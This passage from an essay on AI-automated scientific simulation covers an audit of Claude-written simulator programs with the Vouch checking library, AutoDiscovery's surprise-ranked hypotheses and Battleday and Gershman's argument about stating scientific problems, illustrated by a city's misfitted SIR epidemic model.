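Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 wrote 62 of the programs, and 19 of these gave at least one wrong answer. Of about 6,350 answers, 277 were wrong. Checking that each program exactly reproduced the recorded run removed only 70 of the wrong answers, so the other 207 came from programs that had passed this check. Of those 207, 202 came from a single platform for generating programs, and most followed a change in the probability that a case takes one route or another. These probabilities never vary in the records. A general coding agent wrote 16 of the programs, and none of them gave a wrong answer.

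The researchers propose checking each answer separately with a library called Vouch. Vouch first turns the question into a precise change and confirms that the program reproduces the relevant run. Then it makes similar changes elsewhere. For instance, if another applicant takes an hour longer, that applicant's results must change and nothing earlier may change. Vouch releases the answer only if such a test has passed and none has failed, and it records failures for use with later questions.

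| Claude-written programs | All answers | After the history check | After Vouch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 90.0% | 85.1% | 80.1% |
| Wrong answers | 277 | 207 | 5 |

Vouch also withheld 7% of the correct answers. It needed about 1.5 extra program runs per question and no language-model calls beyond the one that interprets the question. When the researchers added one worker to a team, Vouch released no answers because every program then failed the history check.

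The tests depend on documents that state the true rules, and nobody has such documents for an epidemic. They could detect a program that ignores β, or one in which closing schools on day 30 changes the cases on day 20. The city's fitted SIR model would pass both tests because it responds to a change in contacts as its equations require, but it starts from the wrong number of susceptible people.

### Evidence for a mechanism beyond the fit

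Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, propose a scale for judging what claims a simulation can support. They developed it for social simulations in which language models play the people. At level 0, a simulation has no defined target. At level 1, it reproduces a defined pattern. At level 2, its builders state which parts stand for which real causes, and at level 3, they add evidence that bears on this claim and could refute it. They quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which multiply numbers correctly but not in the way people do.

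Zhao and colleagues cite a review of 35 such social simulations. For 22 of them, the main check was whether the results seemed believable. That check can justify a demonstration, but not a forecast of what a new policy would do.

The city's fitted model is at level 2. More case counts would not raise it to level 3, because both explanations predict the same counts. An antibody survey could, because about 77 of 100 randomly chosen residents should have antibodies if the fitted model is right, but about 15 if people slowed the outbreak by staying at home. Records of how much people moved around would also help distinguish the two explanations.

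Experiments on the program are weaker evidence, as with the M-current. If the epidemiologist held the susceptible share at 100%, the simulated outbreak would never slow down, but a shortage of susceptible people would still be the wrong explanation for the slowdown in the city. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) describes MechSim, a system that automates such experiments. Its language-model agents explain a forecast, then change the relevant parameters or assumptions and rerun the simulator to see whether the explanation holds. They can find out whether a predicted benefit of closing schools comes from fewer infections between children or from an assumption about who meets whom. Checking whether that assumption is true of a particular town requires other evidence, which MechSim looks for in the scientific literature.

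### What automation makes worse, and what it makes cheaper

Someone who fits a simulator by hand notices when no parameter setting comes close to the data. A trained network returns a posterior within milliseconds for any input, even one the simulator could never produce. A scientist processing thousands of recordings won't look at each result. Language models add another risk because they can give a fluent, familiar explanation, such as herd immunity, for any program that fits.

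Generated programs are also easy to reuse after conditions have changed. When Abdul-Muumin and colleagues added the extra worker, 47% of the answers from Claude-written programs were wrong. Automated checks can contain the same mistakes as the programs they test. Claude helped write the reference simulators in that study, and the researchers acknowledge that their scores would miss any misreading of the rules that the simulators and the tested programs had in common.

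Errors inside a program are now much easier to find, because a computer can repeat a simulation with altered inputs in seconds. Mismatches with the data are also easier to find, at least where scientists routinely check for them. A language model can also write a rival to a model that already fits. For the city, it could add changing contacts to the SIR model and refit it. Simulations of a return to normal life would then show infections falling in one version and doubling every five days in the other. The epidemiologist would know before the decision that it rested on an untested assumption, but only if a person or the language model had thought of the rival.

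## What scientists still decide

The epidemiologist in the city asked which SIR model best explained the case counts. The model that did so gave a false explanation, and a more thorough search would have returned it too. To find the error, somebody had to decide that people's behaviour was relevant and that an antibody survey was worth its cost. People still made most such decisions in the automated studies.

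### Who chose what

| Choice | People made it in | A program or language model made it in |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific question | Every study | None |
| Data | Nearly every study | MDA, which picked experiments from a range the scientist had set |
| Features to compare | ModelSMC's neuron runs, the crab circuit | The black-hole example, where a network learned its own 32 numbers |
| Parameter priors | ModelSMC | Mishra-Sharma's system, parts of MDA |
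| First simulator | ModelSMC | G-Sim, Mishra-Sharma's system |
| Description of the task | Every study with a language model | None |
| Verdict on the result | Nearly every study | Vouch, for single answers to what-if questions |

Language models now do some of the preparation. In 2023, Schröder and Macke still needed experts to list every possible part of a scientific model, but in Mishra-Sharma's system, Claude wrote both the programs and their priors.

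The choices people kept for themselves can determine a result before the search begins. For example, Wahl and colleagues ruled out bursting channels in their prompt. Delegating a choice to a language model doesn't make it safer, since MDA's language model often set the parameter ranges after seeing the data.

### An agent that looks for surprises

AutoDiscovery, an agent from the research institute Ai2, comes closer to choosing its own questions. It proposes hypotheses about a data set, runs tests of them and ranks the results by Bayesian surprise, the gap between what it expected and what it found. If the agent gave a hypothesis a probability of p before the test and q afterward, a standard measure of surprise, in bits, is

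q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose the agent is analysing an outbreak. It assigns a 95% probability to the idea that hospital admissions follow reported cases, and the data raise this to 99%, a surprise of 0.04 bits. It assigns only 20% to the idea that infections drop at weekends, and the data raise this to 90%, a surprise of 1.65 bits. The second result goes to the top of the list, but the drop may only mean that laboratories close at weekends. Faulty data are often surprising, so results based on them will tend to rank highly.

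Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes how students at the University of Washington tried the agent on their own subjects in spring 2026. Twenty-five teams each proposed a data set and a research question. Staff selected ten projects and narrowed the data for some of them.

One team's agent found that routine tests of a battery's health may wear the battery out. The finding was a correlation, so only a controlled experiment could confirm it. Another team was inserting light-sensitive segments into proteins, and the agent found that the successful insertions were anchored at a few strong points instead of many weak ones. This pattern held for every design the team had tested in the laboratory and matched a known principle of protein binding.

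A third team gave the agent 24,000 simulated configurations of a nuclear reactor. About half of its hypotheses were illogical, and none was worth pursuing. When given measurements from real reactor experiments instead, the agent produced about 15 possible leads. The students blamed the simulated data, because the agent judges how surprising a result is by comparing it with real-world measurements. That can't be the whole explanation, because a team working on polymers used six million simulations and found an apparent exception to a decades-old rule about how chemists estimate an atom's charge.

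The students chose the data and the general question. AutoDiscovery then chose the hypotheses and the tests, and the students decided which results were plausible, which were new and which were worth testing in an experiment.

### The argument that stating the problem is the hard part

Two years earlier, Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, had argued that this division of labour has a deeper cause. They call solving a stated problem the "easy problem" of science and coming up with it the "hard problem". Their argument has five steps:

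1. AI's successes in science have almost all come from problems that people had already stated. To predict the shapes of proteins, for instance, scientists specified the input (a sequence of amino acids), the output (a three-dimensional structure) and a measure of error (how far each amino acid is from its true position). They also supplied a large set of solved examples.
2. A problem of this kind may take enormous engineering effort, but it is easy in the sense that everybody knows from the start what to optimize.
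3. To state a problem, a scientist has to decide which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it must respect.
4. Scientists rarely get this right the first time. They revise the problem while they work on it, perhaps because a theory contradicts itself or turns out to explain more than they expected.
5. The developers of AI systems usually make these decisions once, in advance, when they select the data, the form of the answer and the score.

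Battleday and Gershman conclude that the algorithms of the time could not do the hard part, and that better optimization alone would not change this. They apply the argument to ordinary science as well as to scientific revolutions. A first-year graduate student, for example, has to work out what to study rather than pick from a list of optimization problems.

Their best example is a program called STAHLp, which "discovered" oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that a metal gave off a flammable substance, phlogiston, when it turned into a powder called calx on heating. STAHLp started with two beliefs about mercury:

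mercury = calx + phlogiston

calx = mercury + a colourless gas

Putting the first line into the second gives

calx = calx + phlogiston + gas

This is impossible, because calx would contain itself and two other things. STAHLp then looks for the correction that changes the fewest other beliefs. It adds the gas to the left side of the first line, so that mercury combines with the gas to form calx. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier gave oxygen this role.

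The program needed only these two beliefs because its developers knew which ones mattered. Chemists at the time held many others, some contradictory. They knew that acid poured on mercury gave off coloured fumes, and they had little good evidence that metals other than lead gained weight when heated. Most chemists in continental Europe didn't think air could combine with anything, so their equations could not include gases. They rarely measured the air around a reaction, and many believed that substances could vanish.

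Lavoisier had to decide that air was part of chemistry, develop equipment to measure it, and insist that the total weight be the same before and after a reaction. Those steps turned a confused set of observations into a problem that a simple program could solve.

Battleday and Gershman make the same point about AI Feynman, a symbolic regression program. One of its test tables lists the force between two bodies along with their masses, their six coordinates and the gravitational constant. AI Feynman finds Newton's law of gravitation in this table. Newton, who had no such table, first had to suppose that these quantities were sufficient and that gravity could act across empty space.

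The physicist James Clerk Maxwell kept changing the problem while solving it. He began with only the magnetic effects that Michael Faraday had recorded and pictured them as spinning vortices in a medium. But neighbouring vortices would rub against each other, so he put small wheels between them, as in a machine. The wheels turned out to be a good description of electric current, which brought electricity into the theory. He later added static electricity and the polarization of light.

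All these examples come from histories of great discoveries, written by people who knew how they ended. A developer could also try to make the hard problem easy by searching over problem statements and scoring each one. AutoDiscovery does a little of this, using surprise as the score. People chose that score, which Battleday and Gershman could cite as a difference between scientists and machines. But the difference is less sharp than it seems, because scientists also learn what counts as important from teachers, reviewers and funders. Battleday and Gershman don't think the barrier is permanent, and they propose studying how scientists state problems in order to build agents that can revise their own problem statements.

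### The argument after two more years of progress

Language models have since solved stated problems far beyond the examples of 2024. Von Hippel's *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) reports that Claude took about a month to calculate the ninth level of correction to how particles scatter in a simplified theory. Von Hippel, a physicist turned science writer, had set this challenge for AI companies because the obstacle was the amount of computation, not the lack of an idea. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) describes how Claude also solved two open problems in quantum gravity in November 2026. People had identified all three problems before Claude started.

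An AI system can be given a clear goal and still produce an unsound result. Channing and Ghosh (2025) warn in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that automated research systems are prone to faults such as choosing an unsuitable benchmark or selecting the best result after the fact. Anyone who reads only the final paper is likely to miss these faults, so a scientist judging the result needs to see how the system produced it.

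Checking a result is also much harder in some sciences than in others. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that checking a candidate costs almost nothing in mathematics and program search, whereas a biological test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If each of AutoDiscovery's 15 reactor leads needed three months in a laboratory, testing them one after another would take almost four years. Zitnik proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses and records which results bear on each one.

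The best evidence about stating problems comes from physicist Matthew Schwartz, who stopped assigning problems to Claude and let it look for ones that suited its abilities. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in very different sciences, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Schwartz (2026) writes in *Claude-shaped science* that these connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. He then worked with experts in those fields to steer the toolkit toward questions they cared about.

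Claude could therefore state new problems and solve them, which is more than Battleday and Gershman thought possible in 2024. It was worse at telling which problems were worth solving. A correct calculation in ecology matters if it settles something ecologists disagree about or lets them measure something they couldn't measure before. No program can score whether a calculation matters in a few seconds, so a language model gets much less training in judging this than in calculating.

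The city's outbreak falls somewhere between the two abilities. If the epidemiologist asked a current language model what else could explain the decline in cases, its answer would very probably include people starting to stay at home, because epidemiologists have written a great deal about this. The model would then have restated the problem by drawing on a known idea. Lavoisier could not have done so, because most chemistry of his time lacked the idea that air takes part in chemical reactions.

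In the post introducing its science blog, Anthropic asks what it means to be a scientist when the bottleneck moves "from execution to management". The post also quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who thinks we have entered a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI greatly speeds up research but still needs people. The results from 2026 fit that description. The era could be brief because the gap Schwartz found was in judgement, and nothing in Battleday and Gershman's argument implies that language models cannot acquire it.

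### Whether anyone has to understand the model

Even if an agent could make all these decisions well, Channing and Ghosh would say that something essential was missing if no person could follow the simulator it returned, because they think science is meant to cultivate human understanding as well as produce solutions. They fear that automation will increase research output without deepening anyone's insight. This is partly a claim about what science is for, so successful predictions could not refute it.

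Scientists also have a practical reason to seek understanding. The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought* compares AI-guided modelling with the arrival of the spectroscope, which splits light into its colours. In the 1860s, astronomers saw a yellow line in the sun's light and a green line in its outer atmosphere, and neither matched a known element. They attributed the yellow line to helium, which chemists later found on Earth, and the green line to "coronium", which does not exist. Around 1940, physicists worked out that the green line comes from iron atoms that have lost 13 of their 26 electrons.

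An astronomer who used coronium only to predict the green line would always have been right, since the line appeared whenever the corona was visible. Scientists needed a theory of atoms to discover that coronium didn't exist. The Transmitter expects AI-guided searches to produce both correct explanations, like helium, and wrong ones that still predict well, like coronium. It argues that scientists will need new skills to tell them apart in models they didn't build. The sharp-peaked tuning curve from the mouse visual cortex was like helium, because people could prove from the formula why it solved a puzzle it had not been fitted to.

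Many other researchers expect prediction to come before explanation. Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others have released or begun building large neural networks trained on recordings from human or mouse brains. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams have invested tens of millions of dollars. In November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether networks that predict brain activity well will also help explain the brain, and whether an explanation would have to include the body.

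Those who think prediction and control are enough can point to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed how it works, and withholding it until then would not have helped patients. They can also doubt that every system has an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. Bence Ölveczky, who raised the possibility that complex behaviour has no such explanation, writes in The Transmitter that the traditional approach worked well on the retina and the brain circuit for birdsong. In both, researchers could trace a signal from one group of cells to the next and see what each step contributed. The same approach has not worked as well on the cortex.

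The aspirin example supports a narrower conclusion than it first seems to. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain because they had given it to patients, so they had tested the intervention they were recommending. The city, however, wants to know what will happen before it drops its precautions.

Even then, a model that people understand may not be the better guide. A neural network that had correctly predicted what happened when many other cities reopened would deserve more trust than the fitted SIR model, which any epidemiologist can follow but which has the wrong number of susceptible people. However, an epidemiologist who understands the SIR model can see where to look for the error. The model implies that most residents have already had the disease, and the city can check that with an antibody survey before it reopens.

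A language model could work out the same test, so finding the mistake doesn't require a human who understands the program. But the city would still have to decide whether to pay for the survey and how much risk to accept while it waits. The people deciding can weigh the forecast properly only if a person or an AI system can explain to them which assumption it depends on.
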